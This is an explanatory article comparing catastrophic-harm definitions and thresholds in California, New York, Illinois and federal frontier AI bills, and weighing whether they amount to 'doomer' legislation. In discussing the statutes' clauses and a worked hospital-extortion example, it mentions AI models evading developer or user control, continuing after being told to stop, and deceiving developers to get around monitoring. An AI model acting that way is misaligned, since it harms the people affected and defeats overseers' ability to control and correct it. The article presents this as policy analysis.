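# Catastrophic-harm thresholds in frontier AI bills and the charge that they make "doomer" legislation

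## Frontier AI bills, harm thresholds and the word "doomer"

A catastrophic-harm threshold is the number of casualties, or the amount of damage, at which a law treats a harm as catastrophic. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have put such thresholds into bills on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. Most of these bills now set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Opponents see the definitions as a sign that the bills are based on belief in an AI apocalypse, and call them "doomer" legislation. Defenders answer that lawyers use this kind of language for any rare, large loss. A third group wants AI regulated but thinks the thresholds are too high.

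### What a frontier model is

California's SB 53, the first of these bills to become law, describes a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, general in its output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary pieces of arithmetic. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach that total. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the count includes later training that adjusts a finished model, so a developer that starts below the threshold can cross it afterwards.

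In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature gave two reasons for singling out these models. It worried that, without careful development, the most advanced systems might be able to assist hacking or biological attacks, or might escape control. It also wanted to leave smaller companies alone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under the law at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

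Computing power is only a proxy for danger. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need their own law. But computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can estimate a model's eventual abilities that early.

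### Who the law covers and what harm it is about

SB 53 has three numerical thresholds. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, such as writing and publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers below that revenue threshold must still publish a shorter report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. The harm threshold determines only what companies already covered by the law must look for, assess and report.

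Under SB 53, a company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish its plan and follow it, even if the model never hurts anyone. The act would impose no duty on a ten-person start-up whose small model helped someone poison 200 people, four times the act's casualty figure, because the model was trained with far fewer operations.

The federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the computing threshold and the harm figures but changes the financial thresholds. It has two upper tiers, both measured over 36 months: more than $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion spent on AI development, and more than $5 billion in revenue with at least $10 billion spent.

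Both texts provide for changing the coverage thresholds. SB 53 has a state department review them every year and recommend changes, and the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise them by regulation. Neither process applies to the harm thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If those figures are wrong, a legislature has to correct them, which is one reason to debate them before a bill passes.

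### The bills in order

- SB 1047 (California): passed the legislature in 2024; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the same year.
- SB 53 (California): Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026.
- RAISE Act (New York): Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027.
- SB 315 (Illinois): Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027.
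- FRONTIER Act (US House of Representatives): introduced on July 23, 2026.

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the California bills. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported before the final vote that the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It barred developers from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", the bill's term for harm above the threshold. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed from the recommendations in their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) also treats SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

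New York softened its law in a similar way within a few months. The RAISE Act that Hochul first signed prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", set at 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley explains that the amended act drops the prohibition and adopts California's term, "catastrophic risk", and its figure of more than 50 people. The casualty figure fell by half while the duties attached to it became lighter, so the figure alone would wrongly suggest that New York's lawmakers had become more alarmed.

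Illinois was the third state to legislate, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as "virtually identical" to the other two. Unlike those states, Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would set one national standard in place of these state laws, and its sponsors' summary names all three statutes as targets of its clause on state law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

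### Where "doomer" comes from

Merriam-Webster defines *doomer* as "an extreme pessimist", often one who believes that efforts to solve the problem are futile. A person can expect a very bad outcome without believing that efforts to prevent it are futile.

In earlier English, a "doomer" could be a judge who pronounced sentence or someone who foretold bad outcomes from omens. The modern use began on an internet forum about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then decline, causing economic collapse. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American words and phrases, found it there in a post of February 23, 2005. The writer sorted fellow members into optimists, moderates and doomers, who thought it was all over for the human race. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, wrote that many people in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label",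 though he granted that a lot of them did have an apocalyptic bent. Writers later applied the word to climate change, and then to AI.

In the AI debate, "doomer" still implies a forecast of disaster, but no longer a belief that effort is futile. Goldman used "doomers" in 2024 for pessimists who push for guardrails against AI's alleged existential risk, and contrasted them with "accelerationists", who want development to go as fast as possible. One of Merriam-Webster's usage examples, from a January 2025 article in Ars Technica, applies "AI doomers" to prominent backers of a bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, and attributes the label to their critics. But people who campaign for safety tests presumably think the tests might help. Someone on the peak-oil forum had already made this distinction in March 2005, calling another member "a fighter, not a doomer" because nobody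 who thought all effort futile would go to so much trouble.

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who expects AI to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. This definition is loose, because "expects" can cover a wide range of probabilities. People who work on AI safety trade estimates of p(doom), the chance that AI leads to such an outcome. Someone who puts it at 5 percent thinks humanity will very probably be fine, but may still want strict regulation for the same reason that a homeowner with a 1 percent chance of a fire buys insurance. Whether to call someone with that estimate a doomer is largely a matter of taste.

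### Calling a bill "doomer"

A bill can't expect doom, so critics must mean something else when they call one "doomer". They might mean that the people who wrote, funded or lobbied for it believe AI will probably destroy us. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of SB 1047's supporters with ties to effective altruism (a philanthropic movement, part of which is strongly concerned with AI and extinction). His remark is about the supporters and would apply equally well whatever the bill contained.

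The charge might instead be that the definitions and duties make sense only to a reader who already thinks an AI apocalypse likely. That claim has to be tested against the bill's text, which may not reflect its sponsor's outlook, since a pessimistic senator can write a modest bill and an optimistic one can copy a definition from another state without asking who thought of it.

Three governors have now signed nearly the same definition into law, and the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, have introduced a close variant in Congress. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists their reasons, which include public safety, a single national rule and American competitiveness. Critics whose claim is about the people behind a bill have to make it again for each bill, because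 the people change. If the claim is instead about the text and it holds for SB 53's definition, it also holds, with small adjustments, for the others. Critics who point to the thresholds are making this claim about the text, whether or not they also make the one about people.

### Tail risk, existential risk and 50 casualties

A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do very large damage. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a probability curve. An accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year and would kill 10,000 people causes ten deaths a year on average, the same as a hazard that reliably kills ten people every year. Yet in about 99 decades out of 100, the accident will not happen. Experience is therefore a poor guide to such risks, and much of the dispute over AI thresholds is about what to use instead.

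An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is also a tail risk if it is improbable. Most tail risks, though, are far from existential. A dam failure, for example, could drown a town without threatening humanity's survival or prospects. A doomer in the strongest sense thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, and so does not regard it as a tail risk.

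With about 8 billion people alive, 50 casualties amount to one person in 160 million. A full airliner carries more than 50 people. Serious injuries count toward the 50 as well as deaths, although Brookings gives the figure as fifty deaths. The other half of the threshold, $1 billion, is about a thousandth of one percent of annual world economic output. The California legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 do not mention extinction.

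This distance is a difficulty for anyone who takes "doomer bill" literally, but it doesn't settle whether the label fits, because the threshold sets only a minimum. An event that killed everybody would meet it, and so would one that injured 51 people. A supporter worried about extinction and a supporter worried about an attack on a water system can therefore vote for the same sentence, and the threshold alone doesn't show which worry led to it.

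### Four questions for any definition

Whether a harm is large enough to meet a bill's threshold depends on the casualty and damage figures and on the rule for adding up harms. A fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a million people causes $2 billion in losses, but if the definition is limited to a single incident, a court would first have to decide whether there had been one fraud or a million.

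The statutes count a harm only if it happens in one of a few listed ways: roughly, the model helps with a weapon, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control. If engineers relied on a chatbot's faulty calculation and a bridge fell on 60 people, the harm would not meet the definition, even though it would reach the casualty threshold.

The definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no percentage for how likely it must be. The doomer charge is mainly that the drafters think disaster is likely, yet the numbers critics quote as evidence describe the size of the harm. The FRONTIER Act does address probability elsewhere, by requiring outside assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

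The bills differ in their legal consequences. SB 1047 would have kept some models off the market. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risk, publish its plan for managing that risk and follow the plan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act goes further, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend a model's development or use on a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

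## What the definitions say, clause by clause

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one sentence of about 130 words, then lists a few exclusions. The amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act follow this definition closely, so most points about California's text apply to all three.

AGORA's copy defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

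### The risk and the developer's part in it

The act defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the developer's position would have seen that something of the kind could happen, even if it was unlikely. "Material" excludes at least negligible risks, but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths would count. In practice, each large developer makes the first judgment, because SB 53 leaves it to set its own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

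The risk can arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Only deployment involves making the model available to outsiders, so the definition also covers a model that never leaves the company's servers. Storage matters because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can run a private copy and remove its safeguards.

A developer can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. If a chatbot gives a poisoner the one step he was missing, the developer has plausibly made a material contribution to the deaths, even though the poisoner is still their main cause. The developer would not meet this standard if the chatbot had only corrected the poisoner's spelling.

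### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill doesn't define "serious injury", so a court would have to decide whether a broken wrist counts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of "more than 50 deaths" in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. Like Brookings, it left out the injuries, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is.

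The $1 billion has to be damage to or loss of property, which may be "tangible or intangible". Wrecked machines count, and presumably so do erased databases and stolen money. A separate section of the act excludes a fall in the value of equity, so if a company's shares lose $40 billion after a hack, none of that counts toward the threshold.

Whether lost income counts is less clear, though the wording better supports excluding it. A hospital that cancels a week of operations loses revenue, which on an ordinary reading is not damage to property. But the legislature expressly excluded equity, which suggests that some purely financial losses would otherwise count. A plaintiff could argue that losses it didn't mention, such as lost income, still do.

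SB 53 also doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047's dollar figures would have risen every year with California's consumer price index. SB 53's threshold will therefore fall in real terms unless the legislature raises it. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in 2036 would be worth about $740 million in 2026 money.

The casualties or losses must come from "a single incident", which is also undefined, so courts would have to decide how to count a series of related attacks.

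### The listed routes

The weapons route requires "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. This excludes help that any chemistry student could give, as well as help with guns or conventional explosives. If a model helped a man plan a truck bombing that killed 200 people, the attack would fall outside SB 53's definition because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon and the man was in charge throughout.

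The clause on unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The drafters needed that last phrase because criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, and the phrase avoids the question of whether a model has one. Accidents mostly fall outside this clause. If a model that sets drug doses miscalculates and 60 patients die, the clause does not cover the deaths, because a pharmacist who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault.

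An attack also falls outside this route if a person steers the model throughout. A gang could use a frontier model at every step of a $5 billion cyberattack, and the attack would not count in California as long as the gang kept meaningful control. It is unclear how much control is meaningful. Someone who types one instruction and leaves the model to run is probably not supervising it, but a company that checks a log every morning could plausibly argue that it is supervising the model.

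The clause on evading control is the shortest, and it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. The word "evading" suggests something the model does, rather than a broken connection that leaves the operator unable to reach it. This clause is the closest to the stories about runaway machines that the word "doomer" calls to mind. The same figures still apply, so a model that ignored an order to stop and then did $3 million of damage would have evaded control without reaching the catastrophic-harm threshold.

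### The exclusions

Information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" does not create a catastrophic risk. Because this test covers form as well as content, a developer can't easily claim that a toxin protocol was already public if its model assembled and checked steps scattered over a dozen papers. The public source must also be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's would have answered the same question.

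The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which rules out most military use. It still covers unlawful federal activity and the activity of state and foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This looks redundant, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure companies whose models run inside other people's products.

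### How the wording changed

SB 1047 had a looser definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that Governor Newsom vetoed, used the term "critical harm" for four kinds of event:

- a CBRN weapon that causes "mass casualties";
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, with the same figures;
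- "other grave harms" to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not give a number for mass casualties, so a developer could not have known whether 15 deaths were enough. Nor could it have treated the list of harms as complete, because a residual clause covered comparable harms. The bill's exclusion for public information was also different. It covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a model covered by the bill, so the output of a small AI model would have counted as a public source.

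The bill changed between June and August 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the crime clause then applied to a model "autonomously" committing a serious or violent felony. By August, the model needed only to act with "limited" human oversight, and the clause covered any listed crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The cyberattack clause gained the words "providing precise instructions", which extended it to attacks by human hackers who follow a model's directions. The developer's duty, however, became lighter. In June, its safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk, but by August the standard was reasonable care.

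SB 53 went through a similar revision, this time mostly in the companies' favor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, gives the casualty figure as more than 100 people. That draft counted damage to "rights in money or property" and harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It also covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack, whether or not a person was supervising it. By September the legislature had widened the definition by lowering the casualty figure to 50, but nearly every other edit narrowed it. The legislature removed the scheme and the course of conduct, limited the cyberattack clause to unsupervised attacks, and added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity. The September analysis presents changes of this kind as concessions to the bill's opponents.

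New York started from a different text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which became the first RAISE Act, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". It listed only two routes to that harm, CBRN weapons and crimes committed by a model with no meaningful human intervention. It did not list evading control as a separate route, and it had no single-incident rule or exclusion for public information. An earlier Senate print also covered harm from a model's "creation", but the legislature dropped that word before passage.

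The first RAISE Act defined the developer's role in harm done by people using a model more carefully than SB 53, which uses only the words "materially contribute". Under the RAISE Act, the developer's activities counted as the cause of such harm only if they were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

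The act still drew complaints about vagueness. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, which has supported regulation, calling some key definitions "overly broad/unclear". (The same piece gives the casualty figure as 100 million people, which is a million times too high.) When Governor Hochul signed the act, she similarly complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments met her concerns by aligning the act with California's. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeals the entire old article and substitutes SB 53's definition, including its exclusion of equity.

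The FRONTIER Act came out of a larger federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The text from the U.S. House of Representatives changes California's weapons clause by replacing "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available" and by adding cyber weapons to the list. The addition means the definition could cover a gang that used a model to build destructive malware. The wording may still change. As of mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

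| Text | Casualties | Financial loss | Lost equity value | How harms add up | Listed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million of "damage" (no such alternative for CBRN weapons) | Not mentioned | Cyberattack clause includes a "series" of attacks | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited oversight; comparable grave harms |
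| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Exclusion came later | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | CBRN weapons; conducting or assisting cyberattacks; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Does not count | Single incident | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or four crimes; evading control |
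| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property" | Not mentioned | No rule | CBRN weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Does not count | Single incident | As SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Does not count | Single incident | As SB 53, plus cyber weapons |

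The table omits Illinois because its definition is nearly the same as California's. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk that comes with the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the act specifies no number of deaths or sum of money, its definition covers slow and scattered harms that no American text in the table would cover, but it gives companies a much less clear idea of where the threshold is.

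### What the definitions trigger

SB 1047 defined a developer's duty of care in terms of critical harm, and the duty began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A critical harm would not by itself have made a developer liable, because the attorney general still had to show that the developer had violated the act. The attorney general could also seek a penalty without a critical harm, if a violation caused bodily harm to one person or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

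SB 53 uses its definition mainly to set what companies must write about. A large developer must publish a plan describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but the state sets no standard for how low the risk must be. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of such risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from one. For these reports, the definition covers all foundation models, so an employee can report a dangerous model that is too small for the rest of the law to cover.

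The first version of the RAISE Act required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, banned the deployment of models that posed such a risk, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban. It requires companies to publish a plan and follow it, much as California does, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

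The FRONTIER Act uses the same definition much more widely. The definition helps determine what a company must publish and have audited, when the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model, and what the states may regulate. The clause on state law would bar states from imposing new obligations concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk on "artificial intelligence developers", which the bill defines to include anyone who builds an AI model. Read literally, this would stop a state from making a small company disclose its catastrophic risks, even though the federal act would not cover that company.

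The suspension power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is awkward because, read literally, it does not require the Secretary to show that the harm itself is close. A model that could help make a nerve agent may present a catastrophic risk today even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might insist that "imminent" means more than this, but the drafters could easily have written "imminent catastrophic harm".

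The Secretary could act quickly by first issuing a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if time was too short. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could have a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could not review the order until the Secretary had made it final, except on constitutional challenges. Such orders are by far the strongest consequence that any of these texts attaches to the definition, and loose wording would harm a company most here.

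### Benefits that outweigh the risk

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act set their thresholds at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but neither defined the phrase. Of these texts, only the FRONTIER Act explicitly weighs benefits against risk. A model meets the Act's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if the model's precautions are good enough that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

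The simplest way to apply this is to multiply the probability of a disaster in a given year by what it would cost. The model passes if its expected benefits for the year are greater than that expected loss. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $30 billion a year but be capable of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the probability is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. If better safeguards bring the probability down to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes.

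It passes with a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a $10 trillion disaster, which many people would find alarming. The test would not require the developer to spend another $10 million on precautions, even if they would halve the remaining risk, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test allows. The bill gives no method for putting a price on deaths, or for weighing profits to one group against injuries to another.

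An independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal license, would make those choices first, but it must propose its methods to the Under Secretary of Commerce before starting work. Only "very large" developers would need one. The assessor would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, and the developer would have to respond within 14 days. If a failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise, the bill penalizes refusing access or skipping reports, but not failing the test itself. An assessor can lose its license for passing bad models, which gives it a reason not to be lenient.

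This test makes sense only if one believes that a model can carry some catastrophic risk and still be worth having. Someone convinced that advanced AI will probably kill everyone would have little use for it, since no benefit could outweigh that.

### Incidents far below the threshold

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", and most kinds require far fewer than 51 casualties. In SB 53, the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and injury to even one person from a loss of control or from unauthorized access to a model's weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

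Setting this line so low makes sense, because if companies had to report only catastrophes, the state would learn nothing until one had happened. In its findings in SB 53, the legislature refers to informing the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", and for that purpose the authorities need to hear about near misses.

California's July draft made any theft of model weights reportable. Under the final text, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless the theft led to a death or an injury. The FRONTIER Act returns to the wider rule for stolen weights. It also goes further than the July draft on loss of control, which a developer would have to report even if it did no harm. California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours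 after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### One attack under every text

Imagine that a criminal pays for access to a frontier model, tells it to extort money from a hospital group, and leaves it running over a weekend. The model locks the records of 30 hospitals. Nobody dies, but 12 patients are seriously injured because their treatment comes too late. The losses come to $1.2 billion:

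- $600 million in ruined equipment, erased data and ransom payments;
- $450 million in canceled treatment and emergency staffing;
- $150 million off the market value of the hospital group.

This is a critical harm under SB 1047. Hospitals fit the bill's description of critical infrastructure, the model carried out the attack, and the first $600 million exceeds the $500 million threshold. The harm qualifies regardless of whether 12 injuries are "mass casualties" or whether the 30 break-ins are one attack or a series. The attorney general would still have to prove that the developer had violated the act, for example by taking too little care. If that were proved, and the computing power for training had cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $20 million, plus damages.

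The result is less clear under the July draft of SB 53. Twelve injuries are far short of 100, so the attack would have to meet the monetary threshold. If canceled treatment and emergency staffing count as damage to "rights in money", the total is $1.05 billion even without the fall in market value, just enough to pass. The weekend's acts would count together as a scheme or course of conduct. On the same assumption about damage, the total also passes the first RAISE Act's threshold. Under that act, however, the developer could argue that the criminal caused the harm, and the state would have to show that his conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of what the developer did and that better precautions could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

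Under SB 53 as enacted, the attack probably falls short of the harm threshold. The model's conduct fits the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks, but there were 12 casualties, fewer than the 51 required, and only $600 million of the loss is clearly property. The law expressly excludes the fall in market value. Unless a court accepts lost income and staffing costs as loss of intangible property, the total stays $400 million below the threshold. A court could also treat the 30 hospitals as 30 separate incidents, averaging $20 million each. The amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act give the same result. The FRONTIER Act's extra wording about cyber weapons covers another kind of conduct but doesn't change how the harm is counted.

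Now suppose the hospitals had lost the $450 million replacing burnt-out scanners rather than canceling treatment. The patients are no worse off and the hospitals have lost the same amount, but property damage is now $1.05 billion, which meets the dollar threshold in all three current texts if the attack counts as one incident.

The current definitions are about risk, so damage below $1 billion doesn't exempt a developer. A model that did $600 million of property damage in one weekend attack could well do twice as much in another, and a large developer would have to address that possibility under its own published plan, both before and after the attack. The Secretary of Commerce could also cite the attack as evidence for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act without having to show that it caused $1 billion in damage.

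Under the reporting rules, the attack may not count as a critical safety incident in California, in New York or under the FRONTIER Act if the losses are below the threshold, despite 12 serious injuries. The criminal told the model to extort money from hospitals and it did, so it arguably never escaped its user's control. Nobody stole its weights, and it did not deceive its developer. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, because its reportable incidents included the unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm. The first RAISE Act also listed unauthorized use, as long as it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The current texts would require a report if the criminal tried to call the attack off and the model carried on, because the model would then have escaped its user's control and one injured patient would be enough.

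## The case that the thresholds reveal a doomer bill

The critics sensibly assume that the harms a statute defines show what worried its drafters. AI can do many kinds of damage, but SB 1047's drafters picked weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by barely supervised machines, all on a scale no AI system had ever reached. One of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, is best known for warning about human extinction. The strongest form of the charge is that the drafters wanted to prevent an apocalypse and wrote lower thresholds into the bill because few legislators would have voted for one that mentioned extinction.

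### Who makes the charge

Brian Chau, then executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, made the full argument and used the word "doomer." His article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* appeared in the magazine Reason. He went further in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an essay in From the New World on the August 2024 amendments. He wrote that SB 1047 would harm AI research to relieve the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety.

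Among elected officials, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, came closest to this view. In an August 7 letter to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, she wrote that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But she did not call anyone a doomer, and she said she was confident of Wiener's good intentions. Chau quotes another statement of hers and offers to spell out what she had "implied far more carefully", which attributes much more to her than she wrote to Wiener.

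Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, criticized the definition of "hazardous capability" in an early version of the bill, which covered harms such as $500 million in damage. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he called the term unreasonable because no developer can ensure that nobody will ever use its model to do that much harm. This is an objection to liability, and it would apply equally to a threshold of $5 million. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known skeptic about AI's abilities, took the other side in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. He asked whether the AI industry should get a free pass however much damage it did: "Why them, when we don't do that for anyone else?"

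Ng came closer to the doomer charge that August in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), warning Governor Newsom against "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms". An Ars Technica writer mocked the definition directly, in an article that Note's *From sci-fi to state law* reposts. The writer quotes the clause on CBRN weapons and adds "hello, Skynet?", a reference to the computer system that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. The joke doesn't fit the clause well, because the clause most obviously applies to a person who gets a model's help with a weapon.

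Other critics targeted the supporters. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that many of them had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed this on inexperience and "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be". Garry Tan's remark about effective altruists also targeted supporters and didn't mention the definitions.

Two of the bill's most influential opponents never made the charge. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the bill "well-meaning" in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), but complained that it would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

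The suspicion returned in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. On the right, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, noted that such warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, described the mood as "mass panic". A month later the casualty figure was in the news because Anthropic had put it in a draft federal bill, but now the complaint was the opposite. Both Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), from the left, and Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026), from the right, presented 50 as the number of people who would have to be in danger before action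 was taken.

### Fear of runaway machines

The clause on evading control is the part of the definition a skeptic would be least likely to write. People already build weapons and break into computers, so a legislator can worry about those harms while thinking of AI as just another tool. A legislator who thought of AI that way would have little reason to write about it escaping control. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated", and that most people who worried about it were confusing a model that sounds intelligent with one that is. If he is right, the clause describes something that will hardly ever happen, and it probably came from someone who already feared it.

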